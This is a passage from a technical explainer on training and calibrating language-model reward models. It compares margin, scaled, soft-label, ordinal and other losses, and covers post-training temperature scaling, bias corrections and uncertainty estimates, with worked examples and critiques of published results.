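Let $\Delta$ be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Meta's developers used a margin loss for Llama 2, a family of language models from 2023. It subtracts a number $m$ from the gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m).$$

According to *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better". *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the margin made Meta's helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose responses were easy to tell apart.

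Wang and colleagues introduced a scaled loss, which puts the grade outside the logarithm as a weight $w$ of 1, 2 or 3:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -w\,\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

This has much the same effect as including every "much better" pair three times in the training data.

A soft-label loss instead gives each grade a target probability $p$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -p\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

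Typical targets are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, from the strongest grade to the weakest. The table shows all four losses for the example pair. The slope is the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap, so a negative slope means training widens the gap.

| Loss | Setting for "slightly better" | Loss at a gap of 1 | Slope at a gap of 1 | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 0.313 | −0.27 | Infinite |
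| Margin | $m = 1$ | 0.693 | −0.50 | Infinite |
| Scaled | $w = 1$ | 0.313 | −0.27 | Infinite |
| Soft label | $p = 0.75$ | 0.563 | −0.02 | 1.10 |

The last column follows from the derivatives. For the margin loss the derivative is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta-m))$, and for the scaled loss it is $-w(1-\sigma(\Delta))$. Both are negative at every finite gap, so a wider gap always lowers the loss, as with the plain loss. For the soft label the derivative is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, which is zero at

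$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log 3 \approx 1.10.$$

Beyond that point, training narrows the gap. The size of the loss is by itself a poor guide to how much the model has left to learn. With a target of 0.75, the loss can't fall below 0.562, so a model with a loss of 0.563 has almost nothing left to learn from this label, even though its loss is higher than 0.313.

Adding a margin to the loss pushes the two scores further apart without setting a target or an upper limit for the gap between them. With a margin of 1, the loss still pushes the scores apart when they already differ by 1, almost twice as hard as the plain loss does. A larger margin keeps that push strong at wider gaps.

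### Which gaps still give probabilities

In practice, conflicting labels on the same or similar pairs usually keep gaps finite. Suppose 75% of annotators call A slightly better, 25% call B slightly better, and the model trains on all of their labels. For the margin loss, setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1+e^{\Delta-m}}{1+e^{-\Delta-m}},$$

where $q$ is the share who prefer A. With $m = 0$ the right side equals $e^{\Delta}$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. With any other margin it isn't.

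| Loss | Gap after training | Predicted probability for A |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Margin of 1 | 1.78 | 0.86 |
| Weight of 1 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Target of 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

Training with a margin makes the reward model overconfident by 11 percentage points, and more data wouldn't correct this. Training on soft labels makes the model underconfident by 12 points, because they count the disagreement twice.

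The scaled loss gives the right probability here only because annotators on both sides feel equally strongly. If 70% of annotators call A much better and 30% call B slightly better, the weights are 3 and 1, and the predicted probability for A is $2.1/(2.1+0.3) = 0.875$ instead of 0.70. With margins of 3 and 1, it would be 0.96. The probability learned with a scaled loss is therefore closer to each side's share of the total strength of feeling than to its share of annotators.

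The plain loss suits individual labels, but soft labels are a better fit when the data set has only one consensus grade per pair, as in the HelpSteer data sets. If every such pair is graded "A slightly better", the plain, margin and scaled losses have no dissenting labels to limit the gap. The soft label then gives the right answer, provided that 75% of people agree with a consensus of "slightly better".

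### Margin matching

Kim and colleagues compute the soft label from ratings instead of fixing one target per grade. Their method, Margin Matching Preference Optimization (MMPO), sets the target to

$$p = \sigma(\gamma\, m),$$

where $m$ is now the difference between the two responses' ratings and $\gamma$ is a constant that sets how quickly a difference in quality turns into certainty. With $\gamma = 0.5$, rating differences of 1, 3 and 5 points give targets of 0.62, 0.82 and 0.92. With $\gamma = 1$, they give 0.73, 0.95 and 0.99. The loss for a pair is lowest when the reward gap equals $\gamma m$, so the method trains the model to reproduce rating differences on a new scale.

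Calibration depends on $\gamma$. Kim and colleagues chose it by accuracy on validation data, but accuracy is a poor guide here. If a model matched its targets perfectly, doubling $\gamma$ would double every reward gap without changing any ranking, so accuracy would stay the same. A developer who needs probabilities should choose $\gamma$ by log loss on held-out human labels.

MMPO improved the average RewardBench accuracy of reward models built from Gemma, Google's open-weight language model, and trained on UltraFeedback. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 65.7% with 2 billion parameters and from 73.3% to 74.6% with 7 billion. The larger model gained 5.3 points on the harder chat prompts and 3.4 on safety, but lost 6.1 on reasoning, where the smaller model gained 4.5. These results are modest evidence for the method, since the average gains are only one or two points and the changes vary widely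 across categories.

The best-of-n results also favor MMPO. Kim and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of up to 256 responses to each MT-Bench question, and GPT-4 scored the chosen responses from 1 to 10. With MMPO, the scores kept improving as the number of responses grew. With the plain loss, they peaked at 64 responses, and for the 2-billion-parameter model they fell slightly at 256. Choosing among more responses gives a reward model more chances to overrate a bad one, so MMPO seems to have reduced such mistakes. This suggests that MMPO improved ranking, but best-of-n selection doesn't test calibration.

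#### Results from direct preference optimization

Most of the experiments with MMPO don't involve a separate reward model. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model itself on preference pairs. DPO treats

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

as the reward, where $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from the model before this training, and $\beta$ is a constant. These implied rewards go into the same Bradley-Terry loss, so the soft targets of MMPO fit in without other changes. The table gives MT-Bench scores.

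| Model and preference data | Before preference training | DPO | DPO with MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The gains are much larger on SHP, the data set of Reddit votes, where plain DPO made the 7B model worse. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because human preferences are noisier. Their sampling may also have contributed, because they drew 55,000 SHP examples evenly across score differences and so included many near-ties, for which a target of 1 is least accurate.

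The gain of 0.13 on UltraFeedback is probably within the noise of the test. In another experiment, removing the 6% of UltraFeedback pairs with the smallest rating differences lowered the DPO score from 7.40 to 6.93, while removing 65% of the pairs lowered it only to 7.07. There is no obvious reason why the smaller cut would do more harm, so a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between training runs is weak evidence of a real effect.

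Uniform label smoothing is a simpler way to avoid targets of 1. It lowers the target to the same value, such as 0.9 or 0.8, for every pair regardless of grade. Both settings scored 7.12 on UltraFeedback, below plain DPO. Smoothing trains the model toward the same reward gap (2.20 for a target of 0.9) on both obvious and close pairs. If the labels already reflect disagreement, smoothing also counts it twice.

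Kim and colleagues also found a much lower ECE with MMPO than with plain DPO, which was overconfident at some probability levels and underconfident at others. They measured this on the part of RewardBench that draws on older preference data sets, using the implied rewards of two 7B language models after DPO, not the separate reward models. The result supports the idea that soft targets help calibration, but confirming this for reward models would require repeating the measurement on them.

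The training curves suggest how the improvement might arise. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the implied gaps grew slowly under both methods for the first two passes over the data. In the third pass, the gaps rose sharply under plain DPO and its MT-Bench score fell, while under MMPO the gaps stayed moderate and the score rose. The sharp rise under DPO is what one would expect from a loss whose minimum is at an infinite gap.

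### Ordinal regression with learned thresholds

Margins, weights and targets all require someone to decide how much stronger "better" is than "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* proposes learning this from the data through ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The model divides the range of reward gaps into intervals, one per grade, separated by thresholds $\zeta$, so a seven-level scale needs six thresholds.

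The probability of each grade comes from the logistic function. With $\Delta$ now the score of A minus the score of B, the probability that the grade falls below a threshold $\zeta$ is $\sigma(\zeta - \Delta)$. The probability of a particular grade is the difference between the values at its upper and lower thresholds:

$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{upper}} - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{lower}} - \Delta).$$

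The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's grade. Suppose the thresholds are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the gap in the example pair is again 1.

| Grade | Interval | Probability at a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| B much better | Below −3 | 0.02 |
| B better | −3 to −1.5 | 0.06 |
| B slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.11 |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.20 |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.24 |
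| A better | 1.5 to 3 | 0.26 |
| A much better | Above 3 | 0.12 |

For the label "slightly better", the loss is $-\log 0.245 = 1.41$. It looks high only because the model has to predict one of seven grades. With these thresholds fixed, the loss is lowest when the gap is exactly 1, the middle of the interval. Every grade except the two extremes has a finite gap that minimizes its loss.

The probability that A wins depends on the thresholds as well as the gap. In the table, the probabilities are 0.62 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.20 for a tie. Excluding ties raises A's share to 0.77, and splitting them equally between A and B raises it to 0.72. The plain logistic function of the gap gives 0.73, which matches none of these figures, and the mismatch would be larger with wider thresholds. A developer who keeps the reward model but discards its thresholds therefore loses the information needed to turn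 scores into probabilities.

When the thresholds are learned, they and the scores can grow without limit. Once the model places every training pair in the right interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss further. *Beyond Binary Preferences* prevents this by adding a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared thresholds. Values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 worked best. The penalty also helps set the scale of the scores, so the probabilities depend partly on $\lambda$ and still need a calibration test.

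The thresholds can be symmetric, so that "A better" and "B better" need equally large gaps in opposite directions, or the model can learn all six thresholds separately. Separate thresholds can account for an annotator's habit of favouring the second response, but they also make the predicted preference depend on which response comes first, which is rarely desirable in practice. The symmetric version did better on RewardBench in five of six comparisons.

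#### Six comparisons of the losses

The experimenters trained reward models on the graded pairs of HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, starting from the language models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B. The table gives their average accuracy on RewardBench, with the best result in each row in bold.

| Training data and model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Ordinal, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
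| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% | **84.3%** |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9% | **80.0%** | 69.4% | 77.9% |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8% | 78.1% | **80.7%** | 76.8% |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1% | 78.1% | 80.5% | **80.7%** |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7% | **75.6%** | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7% | 73.0% | 70.0% | **76.4%** |

Ordinal regression scored highest in three of the six comparisons, the scaled loss in two and the soft label in one. Ordinal regression averaged 78.5% across all six, and the scaled loss averaged 76.8%. On RM-Bench, a second benchmark that tests sensitivity to subtle errors and to style, symmetric ordinal regression scored highest in four of six comparisons. The margin loss scored highest in one of the other two. A second ordinal loss, which penalises every threshold on the wrong side of the gap, scored highest in the other by 0.1 points.

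Each result comes from a single random seed, and the paper's tests of label noise suggest how much results vary by chance. When the experimenters moved 75% of the training grades up or down by one level, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.8%, but when they moved all of them, accuracy was 84.6%. More noise shouldn't help, so a difference of three or four points between two runs may be luck. The table supports ordinal regression as a good default, but doesn't show that it reliably beats the other methods.

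In the same tests, misjudged grades had little effect on accuracy, because moving a grade by one level can turn "slightly better" into a tie but can't reverse the winner. Replacing grades at random can reverse it, and accuracy fell further, to 80.4% with 25% of grades replaced and 75.7% with half replaced. These results all measure ranking, so they don't show whether the noise made the predicted probabilities less accurate.

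#### Error margins and predicted grades

*Beyond Binary Preferences* also compares the size of the models' errors. When a model ranks a pair wrongly, the error margin is the rejected response's score minus the chosen response's score. For Llama trained on HelpSteer2, the mean error margin on RewardBench was 3.827 with the plain loss and 0.501 with symmetric ordinal regression, which is 87% lower. The largest margins were about 20 and 2.5, respectively.

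The paper treats this as better calibration, but error margins depend on the scale of the scores. Dividing all of the plain model's scores by 7.6 would lower its mean error margin to 0.50 without changing any rankings. The penalty on the thresholds also keeps the ordinal model's scores small, whether or not its confidence is justified. A calibration test would need to include correctly ranked pairs too, because an error at a gap of 3.8 doesn't indicate miscalibration if the plain model ranks 98% of pairs with that gap correctly.

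The plain model may well have been overconfident, since the experimenters trained it for up to eight passes over the data with a target of 1. But error margins can't establish this, and the comparison leaves out the margin, scaled and soft-label losses.

The number of errors also fell, from 433 to 282. But the paper's category scores for the same ordinal configuration imply a minimum of nearly 400 errors, so the 282 figure may come from a different run or checkpoint.

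Comparing the model's predicted grades with the actual grades is a more direct test. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact grade for 29.7% and came within one level for 72.5%. The experimenters then asked whether a developer could get the same result by training with a simpler loss and fitting thresholds to the scores afterward.

| Training loss | Thresholds | Exact grade | Within one level |
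|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Scaled | Fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Soft label | Fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Ordinal, symmetric | Learned jointly | 29.7% | 72.5% |

Joint training looks far better than the alternatives, but they did suspiciously badly. About 22% of the pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference have a grade of 0, meaning a tie, and another 33% have −1 or +1. If the test pairs have a similar mix, a model that always predicted a tie would be exactly right for 22% of them and within one level for 55%, which is better than all three alternatives.

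The likely cause is that the experimenters fitted the thresholds on the same pairs used to train the reward models. Models give unusually wide score gaps to pairs they have memorised, so thresholds that suit those gaps don't suit new pairs. With the margin loss, exact predictions fell from 29.2% on the training pairs to 16.1% on the test pairs. A fair comparison would fit the thresholds on held-out pairs, as one should with any correction after training. The experiment shows that joint training works, but it doesn't show that fitting thresholds later has to fail.

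### Regression on ratings

If annotators rate each response separately, a reward model can learn the ratings directly. The usual loss is the squared error,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{regression}} = \big(r(x,y) - g\big)^2,$$

where $g$ is the annotator's rating. If A has a rating of 4 and B has a rating of 3, the total loss is lowest when the scores are 4 and 3, so the best gap is again finite.

Wang and colleagues call such scores well calibrated because they stay close to the 0-to-4 range of the ratings and keep the ratings' meaning, so a 4 still stands for a perfectly helpful response. Developers can therefore filter single responses with a fixed cut-off. By contrast, the scores of their best Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench. To turn gaps between calibrated scores into preference probabilities, a developer still has to fit the relation to preference pairs, because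 a difference of one rating point need not mean that 73% of people prefer the higher-rated response.

Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer2's ratings and graded preferences to compare loss functions on the same responses. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each loss, starting either from the original model or from a regression model already trained to predict the helpfulness ratings. The table gives each model's overall RewardBench score.

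| Loss | From the original model | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | Not applicable |

The margin loss raised the safety score by 4.1 points but lowered the reasoning score by 3.1, and did not improve the overall score. The scaled loss did better and nearly matched the regression model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also found that the scaled loss beat the margin loss, in five of its six RewardBench comparisons. One reason may be that the margin loss requires a minimum separation in units the developer has to guess, whereas the scaled loss only changes how much a pair counts.

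Starting training from the regression model improved the results with every Bradley-Terry loss, but only the scaled loss beat the regression model's own score of 93.0. Wang and colleagues think that the ratings and preferences contain complementary information. Extrapolating the weights further along the change from the regression model to the scaled model raised the score to 94.1. These scores don't measure calibration, and the extrapolation could change the scale of the reward gaps, so a developer would need to test the probabilities again.

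### Newer methods

The regression and Bradley-Terry models both give each response a single score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* instead predicts a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The probability that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_A(i) \sum_{j<i} p_B(j).$$

Suppose A gets 7 or 8 with equal probability, and B gets 6 or 7. A then wins with probability 0.75 and ties with probability 0.25. The formula counts a tie as a win for neither response, so two identical responses that always get an 8 would each have a 0% chance of winning. A preference probability has to divide the ties between the responses, and an equal split gives A 0.875. The wider distributions can also represent annotators' disagreement about quality, but the method discards that information when it averages each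 distribution into one score for ranking.

Replacing this loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. In tests on role-playing dialogues, the new loss scored 64.3 overall, compared with 63.5 for plain Bradley-Terry and 64.2 for a version that uses grades, which the paper calls Bradley-Terry with margin. Adding labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" for individual responses raised the score to 65.4.

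ResponseRank, the method that Kaufmann and colleagues tested on MultiPref, needs only the order of the grades. For gaps $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_k$, sorted from the strongest preference to the weakest, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{e^{\Delta_i}}{1 + \sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{\Delta_j}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of 0. This comparison always ranks last, so every chosen response should score higher than its rejected partner. With only one real comparison, the formula reduces to the plain loss, so developers can mix graded and ungraded pairs.

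In simulations where faster responses signalled stronger preferences, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83% of the data to match the plain loss. On MultiPref, using annotator agreement as the signal, it matched the plain loss's RewardBench 2 result with about 30% fewer pairs.

With more than one comparison per group, however, the score gaps no longer convert directly to probabilities. For example, if 75% of annotators agree on each pair and the method sorts the comparisons in groups of two using a strength signal that is pure noise, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.70. The logistic function converts that gap to a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.75. Kaufmann and colleagues evaluate strength with the Pearson distance correlation, which is the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted gaps. This correlation stays the same if all scores double, so it can't detect this kind of error.

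#### Margins without grades

Other methods create a margin for each pair without asking for a grade. Chittepu and colleagues show a judge two preferences and ask which is stronger. The gap of the weaker preference then serves as the margin for the stronger one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\Delta_{\text{strong}} - \Delta_{\text{weak}}).$$

Training treats $\Delta_{\text{weak}}$ as a constant. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

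They tested this with DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, averaging over six seeds. When they derived the comparisons from UltraFeedback's ratings, accuracy on RewardBench was 78.9%, compared with 77.5% for margins taken directly from the ratings and 75.5% for no margin. When GPT-4.1-mini judged the comparisons, on a smaller set of 5,000 preferences, every method scored between 73% and 74%. The generated responses still improved, as a larger reward model preferred them to those from plain DPO 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for rating-based margins. The method may therefore be useful for training language models, but it has not produced better rankings with realistic labels.

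Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, compute the margin from the reward model itself. They keep its ability to generate text and subtract its prediction loss on the chosen response from its prediction loss on the rejected one. The margin is large when the model assigns the chosen response a much higher probability. Their reward model ranked role-playing responses 13% better than a Bradley-Terry model. But the margin is partly circular, because it is widest where the model's probabilities already match the label. The prediction loss also adds up over words, so a rejected response can produce a large margin just because it is long.

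#### Testing whether the grades helped

A new loss can improve results even if the grades carry no information. Kaufmann and colleagues trained one version of ResponseRank on randomly ordered strengths. With three passes over the data, it still beat the plain loss on held-out MultiPref pairs, apparently because the ranking loss limited overfitting. On RewardBench 2, only informative signals helped.

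Comparisons of losses should therefore include a run with shuffled grades. If accuracy stays the same, the developer could probably get the improvement more easily, for instance by making fewer passes over the data. Of the methods above, only ResponseRank has been tested this way.

### Matching the loss to the labels

The plain loss is the right starting point when each pair has one ungraded label, preferably with a single pass over the data. If each pair has several independent labels, the developer can train on all of them or use the share of annotators who prefer A as a soft label. Both options give the same average loss and directly train the reward model to predict the probability that an annotator prefers A. Having several independent labels per pair is the best case for calibration and doesn't require an elaborate loss for grades.

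When each pair has one human grade, ordinal regression with symmetric thresholds makes the fewest assumptions about what the grades mean. It predicts both ties and winners, but the developer has to store the thresholds with the model. Soft labels are simpler if later software expects a single score and applies the logistic function to it. Their targets should come from a subset of pairs with many annotators each, not from a preset list such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65.

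If the scores are only for ranking responses, the scaled loss is worth trying first. It takes one extra multiplication and did well in both sets of comparisons. A margin loss is harder to recommend because it distorts the probabilities and has generally done less well on accuracy.

When responses are rated separately, the choice of training method depends on what the reward model will be used to decide. Regression suits judging single responses against a fixed quality cut-off. MMPO suits comparing responses, as long as human labels determine $\gamma$. If annotators or vendors use the scale differently, ResponseRank can use the order of the grades within each group, but the developer then has to fit the probabilities after training.

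## Adjusting scores and estimating uncertainty after training

A finished reward model can rank responses well and still give the wrong probabilities. The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides every reward gap $\Delta$ by one positive number $T$, the temperature:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta / T).$$

A temperature of 2 reduces a score gap of 2 to 1, and the predicted probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73. No gap changes sign, so every ranking stays the same. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps, which corrects underconfidence.

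### Fitting the temperature

The developer leaves the model unchanged and picks the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on held-out pairs. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for image and document classifiers. The search takes a fraction of a second because there is only one number to find.

In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the model predicted 0.9 where the true rate was 0.8, and 0.6 where the true rate was 0.6. The best temperature for these pairs is 1.55, which changes the predictions to 0.80 and 0.56. ECE falls from 0.06 to 0.017, even though the second group's prediction, which was correct, is now 4 points too low. If all the scores were twice as large, the best temperature would be 3.11 and the corrected probabilities would be the same.

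A hundred pairs are too few to estimate even one parameter precisely. The 95% confidence interval for this temperature runs from about 1.1 to 2.8. With 1,000 similar pairs, it would run from about 1.4 to 1.8.

Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective. For one image classifier with 100 categories, it cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while a correction with about 10,000 parameters overfitted the held-out data and raised ECE to 25.5%. Temperature scaling also cut ECE from 6.6% to 1.8% for a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, which is their closest case to a preference pair.

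Isotonic regression did slightly better on the film reviews, at 1.7%. It replaces the logistic curve with a rising step function, so it could lower 0.9 to 0.8 in the example and leave 0.6 unchanged. With preference pairs, the developer should fit it on each pair and a copy with A and B swapped, so that their probabilities still add up to 1. Isotonic regression needs more data than temperature scaling and did worse on most of the image data sets.

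Roitman recommends adding a calibration layer whenever reward scores inform decisions such as routing requests or blocking unsafe responses. Temperature scaling can calibrate comparisons between responses but not the scores of single responses, because those scores still have no fixed zero.

When a reward model scores four responses, the developer can divide all four scores by a temperature before computing the probability that each response is best. However, a temperature that works well for comparing pairs may not work well for choosing the best of four. Thies and colleagues leave calibration methods designed for rankings to future work.

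### Where one temperature fails

Suppose a reward model scores one response 2 higher than the other in many coding pairs and equally many poetry pairs. Annotators prefer the higher-scored response in 95% of the coding pairs and 70% of the poetry pairs. The best single temperature is 1.29, which gives a probability of 0.825 for every pair. Pooled ECE is 0, but the model is underconfident by 12.5 percentage points on code and overconfident by the same amount on poetry.

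*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes using a single temperature as a method for models that work in one domain. Here, separate temperatures of 0.68 for code and 2.36 for poetry would fix both errors and preserve the rankings, because all responses to a prompt share its topic. However, each topic needs its own held-out pairs, and the system has to recognise the topic of a new prompt.

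Errors related to response style are harder to fix. If the model scores a long response 1 point above a short one, but 60% of people prefer the short one, the correct gap is −0.41. Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because dividing 1 by a positive temperature always gives a positive number.

A fitted temperature can become wrong when the data changes. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and the later data come from the same distribution. Suppose a developer fits a temperature of 2 on pairs where a score gap of 2 corresponds to a 73% preference for the higher-scored response. A new language model then produces responses that the reward model scores less accurately, and people prefer the higher-scored one in only 60% of pairs with that gap. The corrected probability is still 0.73, although the right temperature is now 4.9, and the developer would need new labels to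 detect the change.

### Removing a length bias

Researchers also use "calibration" for corrections that don't target preference probabilities. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) use it to mean removing a bias from the scores, mainly the bias towards long responses. They assume each score is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length.

To estimate the bonus, they score a large set of responses and fit a smooth curve of average score against length, using locally weighted regression, which estimates each point mainly from responses of similar length. They then subtract the curve's value at each response's length from its score. The correction requires no preference labels or retraining, and it takes 30 seconds for 300,000 responses on one processor.

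For example, suppose response A has 1,800 characters and a score of 3.0, while response B has 600 characters and a score of 2.2. If the curve is at 2.5 for A's length and 1.3 for B's, subtracting those values gives corrected scores of 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B. A's lead of 0.8 becomes a lead of 0.4 for B.

Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench. The best version first deducted 0.001 from the score for each character, then applied the curve. It raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average, though four models got worse by up to about one point. Applying the curve to markdown formatting instead of length gave an average gain of 1.86 points.

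The method assumes that, on average, true quality doesn't depend on length. If the longer responses in the set are better, the correction removes reward they deserve. Huang and colleagues also fitted the curve to the benchmark's own 5,970 responses, though without using the labels, so it may work less well on other responses.

The correction makes scores nearly independent of length, reducing the average absolute correlation from 0.29 to 0.02. It doesn't calibrate the probabilities, and it changes the spread of the gaps, so a developer who needs probabilities has to refit the temperature afterwards.

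### Correcting the scores of particular models

Some reward models overvalue the responses of particular language models. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, correct this with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the responses of two anonymous models. (The method is unrelated to *ChARM*, which computes margins for role-playing data.)

They start with an overvalued model and a reference model, and have both answer the same 20,000 prompts. The difference between the models' Arena ratings gives the expected win rate of the overvalued model,

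$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\text{Elo}_R - \text{Elo}_O)/400}},$$

where $\text{Elo}_O$ is its rating and $\text{Elo}_R$ is the reference model's. They then look for one offset that, when added to all of the overvalued model's scores, makes its average predicted win rate equal to $P$. Finally, they relabel the pairs with the adjusted scores and train the reward model on them for one pass.

Suppose the overvalued model's Arena rating is 70 points below the reference model's, so its expected win rate is 40%, but the reward model scores its responses 1.10 higher on every prompt, which implies a win rate of 75%. An offset of −1.50 lowers the average implied win rate to 40%, but the reference response then wins every pair, because each relabelled pair records only which adjusted score is higher. Real score gaps vary, so the effect would be smaller, but each model's share of wins in the labels still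 may not match its Arena win rate.

For a Skywork reward model, the correction raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 69.9% to 71.5% overall, and from 68.7% to 73.9% on the chat part. Training on the same pairs without the offset gave 70.0%, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. Across five reward models, the correction raised accuracy by an average of 0.74 points over the original models and 0.64 points over this control.

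The gains were larger for models with more bias. Zhu and colleagues measure bias as the difference between the reward model's win rate and the Arena win rate, divided by the larger of $P$ and $1-P$. The bias was 0.64 for the Skywork model and 0.16 for another model, whose RM-Bench accuracy fell by 0.3 points after the correction. Using a separate offset for each of six prompt categories raised the Skywork model's accuracy to 72.3%, compared with 71.4% for a single offset in the same experiment.

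Relabelling also changed which styles the training data favoured. Emojis appeared in 357 chosen and 150 rejected responses before the correction, and in 193 chosen and 313 rejected responses afterwards. The offset may replace one stylistic preference with its opposite, and a developer should check whether users share the new preference.

CHARM calibrates average win rates between language models. In tests on 24 models, these win rates moved closer to the Arena's, including for two models not used in the correction. An average can be right while the probabilities for individual pairs are wrong, so the retrained model still needs an ordinary calibration test.

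### Turning scores into ranks

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a calibrated reward as the probability that a response scores higher than a random response to the same prompt from the original language model. It estimates this probability by sampling 100 responses per prompt, scoring them all, and replacing a new response's score with the share of the 100 that it outscores, counting ties as half. A response that outscores 83 of them and ties with none gets 0.83.

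The mapping keeps the order of the responses but removes the scale of the scores, so doubling every score or adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt does not change the new values. For the original model's own responses, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. With 100 samples, there is a 95% chance that the estimates for all possible responses to a prompt are within 0.14 of their exact values.

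A value of 0.83 reflects the response's rank among the 100 scores, not the probability that people would prefer it. If the scores differ only slightly, the top response still gets a value near 1, although Bradley-Terry would give it about a 50% chance of being preferred to any of the others. Balashankar and colleagues call reward models "miscalibrated" when their scores don't match these ranks, so a model with perfect preference probabilities could still be miscalibrated in this sense.

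In reinforcement learning, the ranks stop prompts with widely spread scores from dominating. Balashankar and colleagues also transform the ranks to suit how the language model will be used. For best-of-4 sampling, they train on $e^{10u}$, where $u$ is the rank, which puts most of the weight on the best responses. This raised best-of-4 win rates, measured with a larger reward model, by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries compared with the best earlier methods.

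### Uncertainty about the reward

A predicted probability of 0.5 can mean that people are evenly split or that the reward model was trained on too little similar data. More training data would help only in the second case. *RewardUQ* compares methods that estimate the uncertainty due to limited data separately from disagreement among people. Each method produces a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which give the bounds $r \pm \beta u$, where $\beta$ sets their width.

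Suppose A has a reward of 2, B has a reward of 1, and $\beta u$ is 0.6 for both. A's true reward plausibly lies between 1.4 and 2.6, and B's between 0.4 and 1.6. The gap is between −0.2 and 2.2, so the probability for A is between 0.45 and 0.90, with 0.73 as the central prediction. Because the two reward ranges overlap, *RewardUQ* counts the prediction as unconfident.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty |
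|---|---|
| Ensemble of small networks | Spread among 20 small networks that share one frozen language model |
| Ensemble of adapters | Spread among 8 sets of added weights that adjust the whole language model |
| Dropout | Spread among 20 runs of a DPO-trained model, each with random parts of its final layer switched off |
| Bayesian linear head | A probability distribution over the weights of one final layer |

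Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so members of an ensemble can give different scores even when they agree on the gap between two responses. If one member gives responses A and B scores of 5 and 4 and another gives them 1 and 0, both gaps are 1, but the standard deviation of each response's score across the two members is 2.8. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that keeps each member's scores centred near zero.

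The experimenters trained models on UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork data (about 77,000) and the data for Tulu 3 (about 273,000), and tested them on RewardBench. They examined calibration most closely for two models trained on UltraFeedback, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. ECE was below 0.1 with every method. The calibration error of the bounds, which measures how far observed frequencies fall outside them, was below 0.01.

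The low error of the bounds is weaker evidence than it looks. Bounds of 0 and 1 on every pair would have an error of 0 and tell a developer nothing. *RewardUQ* therefore also ranks the methods with a score that credits confident correct predictions and penalises confident errors:

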